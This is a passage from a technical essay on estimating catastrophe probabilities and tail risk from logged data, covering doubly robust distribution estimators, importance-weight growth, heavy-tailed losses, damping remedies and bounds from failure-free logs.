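Suppose we want to estimate the chance that a single job earns nothing, using the faulty model that gives the fast method a 5% failure rate. The direct estimate is 0.025, but the true chance is 0.05. If the logging policy chose the fast method a quarter of the time, those records have a weight of 2. A typical log of 1,000 jobs has 250 fast ones, of which 25 failed. Each failure adds 2 × (1 − 0.05) = 1.9 to the sum, each fast success adds 2 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.1, and the careful jobs add nothing. The sum is 47.5 − 22.5 = 25. Dividing by 1,000 gives a correction of 0.025, which is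 exactly the error in the direct estimate.

This works however bad the model is, provided the weights are correct and the model was fitted on other data. On average, the weighted predictions for logged actions equal the predictions for π's actions, so the two model terms cancel and only the weighted outcomes remain. A good model helps by making the differences in the brackets small, so the large weights multiply smaller numbers.

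The name "doubly robust" refers to cases where the logging probabilities are estimated. The bias is the average, under π, of the relative error in those probabilities times the error in the model, so it is zero if either the probabilities or the model is correct. Suppose the estimated probabilities are all 20% too high and the model predicts half the true catastrophe rate. Every weight is then divided by 1.2, so plain reweighting gives an estimate that is too low by a sixth of the true rate on average, while the doubly robust estimate is too low by a twelfth.

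For sequences, Huang and colleagues apply the correction at every step, working backwards:

$$\hat F_{h}(x) = \bar F_{s_h}(x) + w_h\left(\hat F_{h+1}\!\left(\frac{x-r_h}{\gamma}\right) - \bar F_{s_h,a_h}(x)\right),$$

where $w_h$ is the probability ratio for step h alone. If π would never have taken the action recorded at step 30, then $w_{30}$ is zero and the estimate uses the model from that step on. The first 29 steps still count. Plain reweighting would discard the whole trajectory, as it did for nearly all of Gottesman and colleagues' patients.

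The resulting curve may not be a valid CDF. If a record has weight 9 and return 80, and the model's CDF for that action rises linearly from 0 at a return of 0 to 1 at a return of 100, then the record's contribution to the correction falls from 0 to −7.2 as x rises from 0 towards 80, then jumps to +1.8 at 80. Such records can make the estimated curve decrease, fall below 0 or exceed 1. Huang and colleagues correct this by replacing each value with the highest value up to that point, then clipping the result to between 0 and 1.

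The running maximum can only raise the curve. When low returns are bad, this raises the estimated probability of bad outcomes, which is the safer error. When the log records costs, it lowers that probability, and a single noisy overshoot past 1 sets the estimated probability of every larger cost to zero. To err on the safe side with costs, one can instead estimate the probability of exceeding x and take the running maximum from the largest cost downwards.

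The published guarantees don't reflect the benefit of a good model. For single decisions, Huang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the repaired curve is everywhere within

$$\sqrt{\frac{72\,w_{\max}^2}{n}\ln\frac{8\sqrt n}{\delta}}$$

of the truth. For the earlier log of a million records with a largest weight of 100, this comes to about 2.9, which is useless for a probability. The corresponding bound for plain reweighting was 0.59. The proof allows for the worst possible model, and the paper leaves a bound that improves with the model's accuracy as an open problem. For sequences, the bound contains the largest one-step ratio raised to the power of the number of steps. With a ratio of 2 and 200 steps, that factor is about $10^{60}$.

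### What the correction can do for a catastrophe

Policy B, from the opening section, takes a fatal action in one run in 1,000, and the more careful logging policy takes it a tenth as often. Reweighting 1,000 logged runs usually gave an estimate of zero, but a single catastrophe in the log raised it to 1%. A model that correctly predicts certain disaster after the fatal action and none otherwise contributes 0.1% to the estimate, which is the true value. Its predictions match every record, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.1% whether or not the log contains a catastrophe. If the model instead gave the fatal action a 50% chance of disaster, the estimate would be 0.05% from a log with no catastrophe and 0.55% from a log with one. Both are closer to the truth than the reweighted estimates, and the average over all logs is still 0.1%.

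An evaluator cannot learn such a model from a log in which the fatal action never occurs. Knowledge of that action's effects has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a simulator or an engineer who knows what deleting the backups would do.

A model helps much less if the catastrophe happens at random. Suppose every run has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe whatever the agent does, and the model predicts exactly that. In a log of 1,000 runs with no catastrophe, each record contributes a correction of −0.1% times its weight. The weights average about 1, so the corrections cancel the prediction and the estimate is again close to zero. The direct method would give the right answer here, but only because the model happened to be right.

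This remains mostly true with larger logs. In the earlier example with a million runs, one in ten had a weight of 10 and the catastrophe probability was 0.0001. If those catastrophes were pure chance, even a perfect model would reduce the standard error by less than one part in 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for finite problems in which each situation can occur at only one step. They derive a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator of the CDF, and the doubly robust estimator reaches it when its model is perfect. But the bound still contains the squared importance weights, multiplied by the randomness of the environment. The model removes only the noise from the logging policy's choice of actions.

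That is still useful, because this noise spoiled the previous section's estimate, which came from counting safe runs and subtracting their estimated probability from 1. Before any repair, doubly robust estimates of safety and catastrophe always add to 1, because switching from one event to the other reverses the sign of the correction.

### Tests on known problems

In the 2021 experiments, Huang and colleagues used classification datasets. Each action was a choice of label, and the reward was 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one, so the reward for every action was known. The target policy was a trained classifier. The logging policy followed it 10% of the time and otherwise chose at random, so no weight could exceed 10. They fitted the model on half the log, computed the estimate on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

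On PageBlocks, a dataset for classifying regions of scanned pages, the doubly robust estimator needed about a tenth as much data as reweighting to reach the same error. On OptDigits, a set of handwritten digits, the model was poor when data were scarce, and the doubly robust estimator did worse than reweighting in small logs. It overtook reweighting as the log grew, with a clear advantage beyond about 1,000 records. The direct method's CDF error on OptDigits looked competitive, but its estimates of the mean, variance and CVaR were relatively poor.

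When rewards can only be 0 or 1, however, the probability of a wrong label determines the whole CDF. These experiments therefore test how well the methods estimate a single probability, not how well they recover the shape of a tail.

The 2022 experiments involved recovering real distributions over 200 steps. In Huang and colleagues' version of Cliffwalk, an agent crosses a grid of 4 by 12 squares. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, stepping off the cliff gives −100, and at each square there is a 5% chance of slipping towards the edge. The researchers built the model from observed frequencies and deliberately set its time horizon to 201 steps instead of the correct 200. Their other test used a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and six possible insulin doses. The reward was 1 when blood glucose was in the healthy range, −1 when it was too high and −2 when it was too low. The model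 for this test divided the continuous glucose readings into bins.

The doubly robust estimators had lower errors than every form of reweighting in both environments, for the CDF and for the risk measures computed from it. With very small logs, the direct method was sometimes more accurate still. But the direct method estimated the upper tail of the returns badly, and in Cliffwalk, where returns are costs, the upper tail contains the disasters. The compounding described above is the likely reason, since the largest totals come from repeated falls. The direct method estimated the lower tail well, so its model would have looked accurate to someone who checked it only against ordinary, low-cost runs. The doubly robust estimators did well in both tails.

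### Learning the distribution by repeated regression

Newer methods avoid whole-trajectory weights and need only single transitions (a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation). *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method that starts with an arbitrary predicted distribution for each situation and action. For every logged transition, the method forms a target distribution by taking the current prediction for the next situation under π, discounting it and adding the observed reward. It then refits the model to these targets and repeats. Each round applies the Bellman equation once, so information about later rewards gradually spreads back to earlier situations.

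This avoids multiplying hundreds of ratios and works without the logging probabilities, but the log must cover the situations and actions that π would reach. The proofs also assume that the model can represent the exact result of every update, which Hong and colleagues acknowledge may be too strict in practice.

The refitting step needs a measure of how much two distributions differ, and the method converges only if each round brings the prediction closer to the truth by that measure. Several natural measures don't guarantee this. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For example, a return that is always 0 and a return that is always 1 are as far apart as possible by this measure, and they remain so after discounting by 0.9 turns the 1 into 0.9.

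Wasserstein distance, the average gap between matching quantiles of two distributions, does shrink under discounting, but fitting a model by minimizing its distance to individual records can erase rare catastrophes. Suppose a situation leads to a return of 100 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and to 0 in the remaining case, and each record shows one of these outcomes. The distribution with the smallest average Wasserstein distance to the records puts all its probability at 100, so the fitted model gives the disaster zero probability. Minimizing the average squared difference between CDFs instead recovers the correct distribution, with 0.1% probability at zero. Hong and colleagues prove that a broad family of measures, the functional Bregman divergences, also recover the correct distribution. The family includes the squared CDF difference and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which corresponds to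 fitting by maximum likelihood.

Some valid measures are much less sensitive to rare events than others. Suppose the true catastrophe probability is one in a million, the model predicts one in ten million, and returns run from 0 to 1. The penalty for this error is about $8 \times 10^{-13}$ with the squared CDF difference and $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ with Kullback–Leibler. A model with a separate entry for each situation would reproduce the observed frequency under either measure. A neural network has to trade errors in some situations against errors in others, and correcting the rare-event error barely reduces the total penalty under the squared difference.

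Hong and colleagues tested several versions on seven Atari games, with up to 10,000 logged transitions. The target policy was a trained player that acted at random 30% of the time, and the logging policy was the same player with 40% random actions. Their methods had lower Wasserstein error than earlier ones in most games, but the version using total variation did badly, as expected from the theory. The two policies were very similar, since at any step the target policy was less than 1.17 times as likely as the logging policy to take a given action, but further tests with worse coverage supported similar conclusions.

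In *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) learn quantiles instead of probabilities. Their network takes a situation, an action and a level τ between 0 and 1, and estimates the return below which the worst fraction τ of outcomes fall. To form a training target, they draw a random level, take the network's return at that level for the next situation, discount it and add the observed reward. The loss for level τ adds 1 − τ for each unit the prediction is too high and τ for each unit it is too low. When τ is small, the loss penalizes high predictions much more than low ones, which moves the prediction down into the tail of bad outcomes.

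Earlier quantile methods used a fixed set of levels, whereas this one can estimate the quantile at any level τ, including one in a million. But training draws levels uniformly, so only about one draw in a million falls that low. With any ordinary amount of training, the network extrapolates that quantile from higher ones.

The paper's experiments mostly concern averages. In one test with 3,200 samples, the rewards followed Student's t-distributions, which have heavier tails than the normal distribution. In the most extreme case, where the variance is infinite, estimating the mean by averaging 32 estimated quantiles gave a mean squared error of 0.00093, compared with 0.0113 for a network trained on the mean directly. Kuang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the quantile loss, which is less sensitive to outliers. This helps when the distribution is symmetric, because underestimating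 both tails leaves the average unchanged. The result would be much less reassuring if all the extreme outcomes were disasters, because underestimating that one tail would make the average look too good.

They also applied the method to records of sepsis patients, where its estimates distinguished a learned treatment policy from random, high-dose and low-dose policies more clearly than a standard method's did. Nobody knows the true results of those policies, so the clearer separation doesn't show that the estimates were more accurate.

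### Whether a distribution costs no more than a mean

Kuang and colleagues claim that their method can estimate the full return distribution with the same sample size that conventional methods need for the mean alone. They credit earlier work with a similar result for finite problems in which researchers can sample from a simulator. If their claim also held for tails, most of the difficulties described so far would disappear.

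Kuang and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the estimation error in Wasserstein distance shrinks as $N^{-s/(2s+d)}$, where N is the number of logged transitions, d is the number of inputs to the network and s describes how smooth the quantile function is. This matches the best rate they cite for estimating the mean, which is a strong result because the difference between two means can never exceed the Wasserstein distance. Cliffwalk experiments by Huang and colleagues provide some support. Calculating the mean from an estimated CDF was about as accurate as estimating it directly, for both plain reweighting and the doubly robust method.

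Wasserstein distance gives every quantile level equal weight, so the worst millionth of outcomes counts for a millionth of the total. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and an estimate completely misses a catastrophe that has probability one in a million and lowers the return from 1 to 0. Its Wasserstein error is only 0.000001. Even if the error shrank as $1/\sqrt N$, which is faster than the proven rate, it would take about $10^{12}$ records to rule out such a mistake. Running the policy ten million times would produce about ten catastrophes, enough to estimate their probability to within about a third.

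The error bound for CVaR at level α is the Wasserstein error divided by α. A Wasserstein error of 0.001 guarantees CVaR at 10% to within 0.01 and CVaR at 1% to within 0.1. At one in a million, the guarantee is ±1,000, which is meaningless on a scale from 0 to 1. Estimating a full distribution is no harder than estimating a mean if the goal is average accuracy across all quantiles, but that accuracy guarantees almost nothing about the far tail.

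The proof also relies on conditions that catastrophes tend to violate. The probability density of the return must not be too low near any quantile, but a thin tail has low density by definition. The density must not be too high either, and it is infinite if every catastrophe gives a return of exactly 0. Without the upper limit, the rate that Kuang and colleagues prove is slower, and reaching a given error takes roughly the square of the number of records otherwise needed. Their CartPole experiment, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, did measure error over the whole distribution, but its reference distribution came from 1,000 simulated runs, which would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a one-in-a-million event.

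Using a distance that puts more emphasis on large gaps does not reduce the number of records needed. The Wasserstein distance of order m raises each gap between quantiles to the power m, averages the results and takes the m-th root. With m = 2, missing the one-in-a-million catastrophe produces an error of 0.001 instead of 0.000001. But Hong and colleagues show that for bounded returns the error in this distance shrinks only as $N^{-1/(2m)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. With m = 2 that is $N^{-1/4}$, which reaches 0.001 at $10^{12}$ records, the same number as before. Slower convergence offsets the larger error from a missed catastrophe in the same way for every m.

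Error guarantees are weaker when returns are unbounded. For one of Hong and colleagues' methods, which compares densities, the error in ordinary Wasserstein distance shrinks almost as $N^{-1/2}$ when all moments of the return are finite. If only the mean and variance are finite, the proven rate is $N^{-1/5}$. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes 100,000 times as much data, compared with about 100 times as much at the faster rate.

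Kernel methods use another measure of error, the maximum mean discrepancy. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two outcomes are. It can be used to represent a whole distribution as a single average in a space of functions, and the maximum mean discrepancy is the distance between two such averages. The outcomes need not be numbers, so the approach also works for images or graphs. Zenati, Bozkurt and Gretton (2025), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation of Counterfactual Policy Mean Embeddings*, apply the doubly robust correction to this representation for single decisions. They prove that the error of the model alone shrinks at best as $n^{-1/4}$. The corrected version can reach $n^{-1/2}$ even when the logging probabilities are estimated, for instance if the errors in those probabilities and in the outcome model both shrink as $n^{-1/4}$.

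This method can test whether two policies would lead to different distributions of outcomes. In one set of 100 simulations, the two policies gave the same average treatment, but one mixed two distinct kinds. The new test detected the difference more often than an earlier kernel test or a test that compared only means. An operator could therefore use it to detect when a new policy changes the spread of outcomes but not the average.

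The kernel representation is poorly suited to rare disasters, because the theory requires a bounded kernel. With a standard Gaussian kernel, moving one millionth of the probability to a far worse outcome changes the representation by at most 0.0000014. An error of $1/\sqrt n$ falls to that level only at about 500 billion records. Once an outcome is far enough from the ordinary ones, its similarity to them is practically zero, so a loss of a thousand and a loss of a billion change the representation by practically the same amount.

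## When weights or losses are extreme

In off-policy evaluation, "heavy tails" can refer to a problem with the importance weights or a different problem with the losses. Weights are heavy-tailed when π and β differ so much that a few logged runs count as much as thousands of others, and losses are heavy-tailed when they are occasionally enormous. Running π itself would make every weight 1, but the enormous losses would remain. Many methods handle both problems by damping extreme values, which is much riskier for losses than for weights.

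### How weights grow with length

Small differences between π and β compound over a run. If every action in a run is 1.1 times as likely under π as under β, the run has a weight of 117 after 50 steps, though such a run may be extremely rare. Suppose β chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and π chooses them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The ratios are then 1.1 and 0.9, and the mean squared weight grows by only 1% per step. It is 1.6 after 50 steps, but about 21,000 after 1,000.

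*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives an example with a larger disagreement. In terms of policies, a run has 100 decisions, and β picks a certain option half the time while π picks it 70% of the time. A typical logged run picks it 50 times and has a weight of 0.00016. A run that picks it 70 times, as π typically would, has a weight of about 3,700, but β picks it that often only about once in 25,000 runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the logarithm of the weight is a sum of many terms, so the weight is roughly log-normal. As the number of decisions grows, the typical weight falls towards zero, but rare runs with very large weights keep the mean at 1.

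Most logs therefore don't show how much the weights vary. In about 65% of logs of 1,000 runs, no run picks the option more than 66 times. The average weight in those logs is about 0.22 instead of 1, so the estimated distribution is missing nearly four fifths of π's probability. The standard error calculated from the same weights is around 0.1, but the true standard error is 53. The estimate is still unbiased because rare logs with very large average weights offset the low ones. For example, a log containing one run with 75 picks would have an average weight of at least 259.

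A small reported standard error is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any threshold, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably fall below it, however different the two policies are. They also show that the number of runs needed is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of β from π. This divergence is the average log weight under π. In the example, the required number is about 3,700, give or take a factor of about 50. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) instead bases the required size on the mean squared weight, which here is 2.8 million. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains the difference: squaring lets the rarest and largest weights dominate, while taking logarithms reduces their influence.

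For a catastrophe probability p, the corresponding number of runs is 1/p times the exponential of the average log weight among π's catastrophic runs. For policy B, where p = 0.001 and each catastrophic run has a weight of 10, this gives 10,000 runs, and a log of that size contains one catastrophe on average.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and distrusting the estimate unless the average is below about 1%. In the 100-decision example, a log of 1,000 runs would clearly fail this check. But they also give a case where the check is useless. Suppose β is equally likely to produce any of a million outcomes, and π produces one particular outcome half the time and otherwise behaves like β. A log of 1,000 runs almost certainly lacks that outcome, so all its weights are equal and the largest share is 0.1%, well below the threshold.

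Requiring higher confidence can also greatly increase the error. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2021), in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, prove that the error of plain reweighting can grow as 1/√δ, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. At that rate, lowering δ from 5% to 0.01% multiplies the error by about 22. With well-behaved data, the error grows as √ln(1/δ), so the same change multiplies it by less than 2.

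Weights have a maximum when there are finitely many actions and steps, but they can be unbounded when actions are continuous, such as drug doses. If both policies draw doses from normal distributions and π's variance is at least twice β's, the mean squared weight is infinite. *Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the tail of the weights with an index k, which is larger for heavier tails. The variance of the weighted estimate is finite only if k is below 1/2.

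### Reweighting single steps

We can estimate a mean without the product of ratios. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an agent moving around a circle. Suppose β moves clockwise three quarters of the time, π does so a quarter of the time, and each clockwise move earns 1. Whole-trajectory weights become extreme as the run gets longer. But each policy spends equal time at every position, so we can weight each step by its own ratio alone, which is 1/3 for a clockwise move. Three quarters of the logged steps earn 1, and weighting them by 1/3 gives 0.25, which is π's true average reward per step.

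In general, the weight of a step is its action ratio times a state ratio, which is how often π visits that state divided by how often β does. The state ratio is unknown, but it must make the weighted flow into each state match that state's own weight. Liu, Tang and colleagues train a function to satisfy this balance condition on the logged transitions. In a simulated taxi problem with 2,000 states, their estimates were almost as accurate as running π directly. They improved with longer trajectories, while the estimates from whole-trajectory weights got worse.

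*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) applies the same kind of ratio to auditing. It warns that weights again become large wherever π often goes but the log has little data, and that collecting more runs from β alone may not make the estimate converge.

This trick does not apply directly to the distribution of a run's total. The mean depends only on how often each kind of step occurs, but the distribution also depends on which steps occur in the same run. Suppose an agent does ten jobs with a choice of two tools, one of which is faulty and loses 1 per job. One policy picks a tool at random and keeps it for all ten jobs, and another picks at random for every job. Both use the faulty tool for half their jobs on average, so both have an expected loss of 5. But the chance of losing 10 is one half under the first policy and one in 1,024 under the second.

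In 2022, Huang and colleagues left extending state-based ratios to CDFs and risk measures as an open problem. The state distribution does give the CVaR of a single step's cost, which *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses as its measure of risk. This describes how bad the costs of individual steps can be, rather than the total cost over many steps. In the example, both policies have the same CVaR for one job.

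One way around this is to include the running total of rewards in the state. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes this method, which Bäuerle and Ott proposed in 2011 for finding policies with good CVaR. The final state then contains the whole return, so a state ratio for it would give the CDF of the return. But the ratio for a given total is the average trajectory weight among logged runs that end with that total. Averaging reduces noise when there are many such runs, but in the far tail there are few or none.

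### Losses without a natural limit

A common model for enormous losses is the Pareto tail, in which

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^a \quad \text{for } x \ge m.$$

Here X is the loss, m is the smallest loss the model covers, and a is the tail index. A smaller a means a heavier tail, which is the opposite of how k works. The variance is infinite when a is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite when a is 1 or less.

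Among losses above some value v, the distribution is again Pareto with the same index, but starting from v. The mean of a Pareto distribution that starts at v is va/(a − 1), so the CVaR of the loss is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \text{VaR}_\alpha \times \frac{a}{a-1}.$$

The table shows the results for m = 1 and α = 1%. The last two columns show CVaR after replacing every loss above a cap D with D.

| Index a | VaR | a/(a − 1) | CVaR | CVaR, D = 1,000 | CVaR, D = 1,000,000 |
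|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 19.9 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 21.5 | 3 | 64.6 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| 1.1 | 65.8 | 11 | 724 | 223 | 473 |
| 1 | 100 | infinite | infinite | 330 | 1,021 |

CVaR is infinite for any a below 1, though VaR is always finite. We cannot detect this from a log, since the average of any finite set of losses is finite. Even at a = 1.1, a CVaR estimate from a log tends to be far too low. In 1,000 runs of π itself, with no weighting, the ten worst runs (the worst 1%) typically have an average loss of around 200, while the true CVaR is 724.

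Most published guarantees, including OPRA and the band of Chandak and colleagues, avoid this problem by assuming that returns are bounded. The bounds of Metelli and colleagues are multiples of the largest possible outcome. Zhu, Wan and colleagues note in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2024) that most existing methods need rewards that are bounded or have similarly light tails.

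An evaluator who picks D for a loss with no natural limit therefore partly determines the result. The choice hardly matters when a = 2, but when a = 1 the cap determines the CVaR entirely. A low cap makes the guarantee tighter by leaving out the worst losses. Raising D from a thousand to a million restores most of what was left out, but makes the guaranteed error a thousand times as large. Sometimes there is a real limit, such as the total assets of the company running the system, but harm to other people can exceed it.

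### Remedies that damp the extremes

The simplest remedy for extreme weights is truncation, which replaces any weight above a limit M with M. Metelli and colleagues prefer a smooth version,

$$\frac{w}{1 - s + sw},$$

where s is between 0 and 1. It leaves a weight of 1 unchanged and never exceeds 1/s. With s = 0.1, a weight of 10 becomes 5.3 and a weight of 1,000 becomes 9.9. They choose a smaller s for larger logs, so the bias fades as data accumulate. If the mean squared weight is finite, the error then grows only as √ln(1/δ). The method also has finite variance in some cases where plain reweighting does not.

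Median-of-means works on the outcomes instead. It splits the log into blocks, computes an estimate from each block, and takes their median. Zhu and colleagues use about 8 ln(2/δ) blocks, which is 30 for 95% confidence. Their guarantees require some moment of order above 1 to be finite, but they don't require bounded rewards or a finite variance.

They tested the method on CartPole with 100 logged episodes, adding heavy-tailed noise to the rewards. Their estimates were 1.5 to 30 times as accurate as the ordinary methods', and median-of-means generally did better than a truncated mean. But the noise was symmetric, as in Kuang and colleagues' test, so ignoring the extremes did no harm.

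Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, damp the product of weight and reward. For single decisions with non-negative rewards $R_i$, they estimate the mean reward as

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\lambda w_i R_i}\right), \qquad \lambda < 0.$$

This estimate is close to the ordinary weighted mean when λ is near zero. If λ is further below zero, the exponential of a very large product is almost zero, so increasing the product further has almost no effect.

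The guarantee requires the weighted reward to have a finite moment of order 1 + ε, with ε between 0 and 1, so it covers heavy-tailed weights, heavy-tailed rewards or both. If λ approaches zero at the right speed as the log grows, the bound on the gap between the policy chosen with this estimator and the best available one shrinks as $n^{-\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$. With a finite variance, this is the usual $n^{-1/2}$. For a Pareto tail with a = 1.5, it is almost $n^{-1/3}$, so reducing the bound tenfold takes about 1,000 times as much data. With a = 1.1, it would take about 100 billion times as much.

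Behnamnia and colleagues tested the estimator on 10,000 simulated logs of 1,000 records each, with rewards so heavy-tailed that the weighted reward had infinite variance. In the harder case, its mean squared error was 0.67, compared with 134 for truncated weights and 0.78 for the next-best method. The estimator underestimated the true value of about 5.9 by 0.6 on average.

They also estimated the mean of a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5 and a true mean of 1. With ten samples, their estimate had a mean squared error of 0.13, against 1.54 for the ordinary average. The published entries for larger samples appear to be running averages across the sample sizes. Undoing that averaging gives 0.027 for their estimate and 0.11 for the ordinary average at 10,000 samples. Nearly all of the 0.027 comes from bias, because λ was fixed at −0.1 and the estimate settles near 0.835. The ordinary average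 is closer to the truth in about 97% of samples of that size, but has a higher mean squared error because its occasional large errors are so big.

### Whether damping hides the catastrophe

A method that stabilises a mean by ignoring extreme values may also ignore the catastrophe. Suppose a log contains 1,000 equally weighted runs, 999 with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 10,000. The average loss is 11. Median-of-means with 30 blocks gives 1, because only one block contains the large loss. The log-sum-exponential formula with λ = −0.1, applied to the losses, gives 1.01. Neither estimate would change if the largest loss were ten million. Both methods' error guarantees still hold, but with losses this variable they allow errors larger than 10.

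Behnamnia and colleagues designed their estimator for data in which abnormally large values are noise, and it "ignores terms with large values". In their tests those values were rewards, so ignoring them made the policy look worse than it was, which is the safer error. If losses are entered as positive numbers, the estimator ignores large losses instead and makes a dangerous policy look safe.

Median-of-means becomes more cautious if it uses a bad block instead of the middle one. Zhu and colleagues use a low quantile of the block estimates as a lower bound on a policy's value. In the example, the worst block has an average loss of about 300, which is too high but at least reflects the catastrophe. The tenth percentile would still miss the catastrophe, because two more blocks would have to be as bad for it to show up. *Quantile of Means* (2026) deliberately uses an optimistic quantile, which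 helps an agent explore but would be a poor basis for approving a policy.

Defenders of damping can reply that truncating a weight leaves the loss unchanged, so a catastrophic run with a weight of 1 counts in full however bad it was. Damping works well when catastrophes are unrelated to the policy's choices, as with a random hardware failure. Catastrophic runs then have the same mix of weights as other runs, so dividing by the sum of the damped weights corrects the estimated probability.

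Reducing large weights works badly when the policy's own actions cause the catastrophe, because a careful β rarely takes those actions, so the fatal runs have the largest weights. For policy B, with a log of 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the rule of Metelli and colleagues reduces the fatal weight from 10 to about 7, so the estimated catastrophe probability averages 0.07% instead of 0.1%. If β took the fatal action a thousandth as often as π, the rule would reduce the weight from 1,000 to about 31, and the estimate would average 0.003%.

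Some guarantees for damped weights do not limit the size of this error. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) points out that earlier proofs relied only on the bias being negative. That is enough to show that a policy earns at least a certain reward, but an upper limit on a catastrophe probability also requires a limit on the size of the bias.

With truncated weights, the log can supply such a limit. Untruncated weights average 1 in expectation, so the amount by which the average truncated weight falls below 1 estimates how much of π's probability truncation removed. If we count all of that probability as catastrophic and add it to the truncated estimate, we get an upper limit on p, apart from sampling error. When β takes the fatal action a thousandth as often as π, the ordinary runs all have weights of 0.999. The shortfall is then 0.1%, and the limit equals the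 true probability even if the log contains no catastrophe. For the 100-decision runs, truncating at 100 would remove about 75% of π's probability, so the limit could not be below 75%. A limit that high is useless for approving a policy, but it doesn't make the policy look safe.

Extreme losses need separate treatment. An evaluator can use damped weights to estimate the probability that a loss exceeds a high threshold. This estimate needs no cap D because each run either exceeds the threshold or does not. The evaluator then makes an explicit assumption about the size of losses in the tail beyond the threshold.

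## Catastrophes that the log barely contains or lacks

Estimating the probability of a large loss doesn't require a cap, but it still requires examples of such losses. A log of a million runs may contain only a few catastrophes, or none.

Suppose every catastrophic run has the same weight w. Under β, a run then ends in catastrophe with probability p/w. The estimator averages a quantity that equals w in those runs and 0 in all others, so its mean is p and its mean square is w² × p/w = wp. With n runs, the standard error as a fraction of p is

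$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{wp - p^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{w}{np}}.$$

The log contains np/w catastrophes on average, so the relative error is one over the square root of the number of logged catastrophes. Ten catastrophes give an error of about a third, whether the log has a thousand runs or a billion. Reducing the error to 10% requires about 100 catastrophes, and reducing it to 1% requires about 10,000.

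If the weights differ, the effective sample size of the catastrophic runs alone is what matters. If nine of ten catastrophes have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 100, it is 1.2, and the estimate is hardly better than one based on a single event.

The same arithmetic applies to certification. In the RouterBench tests of Bourigault and Bourigault, the logging policy chose among five language models at random. Certifying that at most 10% of requests would exceed a cost budget took about 1,000 logged requests, compared with about 1,900 for a 5% limit and 8,600 for a 1% limit. When the logging policy chose at random only a fifth of the time, so that weights could reach 25 instead of 5, the requirements rose to about 4,400, 8,600 and 50,300 requests, respectively.

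### A log with no failures

If the log contains no catastrophe, every term in the weighted sum is zero, so the estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero. A bootstrap interval also runs from zero to zero, because it resamples the same catastrophe-free runs. For policy B with 1,000 logged runs, a nominal 95% interval of this kind would miss the true probability at least 90% of the time.

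Mean squared error, the usual measure for estimators, makes this look acceptable. Always answering "zero" gives a squared error of p², while the weighted estimate has one of about wp/n. "Zero" therefore has the lower error whenever np/w is below 1, which means the log contains less than one catastrophe on average. Douglas and colleagues derive a condition under which logging an action is guaranteed to reduce the mean squared error, which amounts to the same threshold. They point out that a log without any of the target policy's actions can score well on mean squared error while giving the designer no information about that policy.

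A clean log does limit p, though the estimate doesn't show it. Let q be the probability of catastrophe under β, and let W be the largest weight any trajectory can have. Since p is the mean under β of the weights on catastrophic runs, p ≤ Wq. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once q exceeds about 3/n. With 95% confidence, then,

$$p \le \frac{3W}{n}.$$

When W = 1, the log comes from π itself, and this is the rule of three from medical statistics. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to tests of language models. Even if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its harm rate could be as high as 0.57%. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a test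 with 313 prompts has a 73% chance of finding no harmful answers. Getting that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, and the largest test suite in the paper's review has 2,100.

Those tests ran the model under evaluation. With records from another policy, the limit is W times as high.

| Clean runs in the log | W = 1 | W = 10 | W = 117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 28 |
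| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 280,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 2.8 million |

The last column uses the earlier example of 50 steps, where each action is 1.1 times as likely under π as under β. W grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the same ratio over 200 steps gives a W of about 190 million. A billion clean runs would then show only that p is below 57%.

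A policy also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of a clean log. If catastrophic runs have weight W, a policy whose true p equals 3W/n has only a 5% chance of a clean log. Its p must be about four times lower for an even chance and nearly 60 times lower for a 95% chance. An evaluator who wants to certify a catastrophe probability of one in a million should therefore plan for a log that contains some failures.

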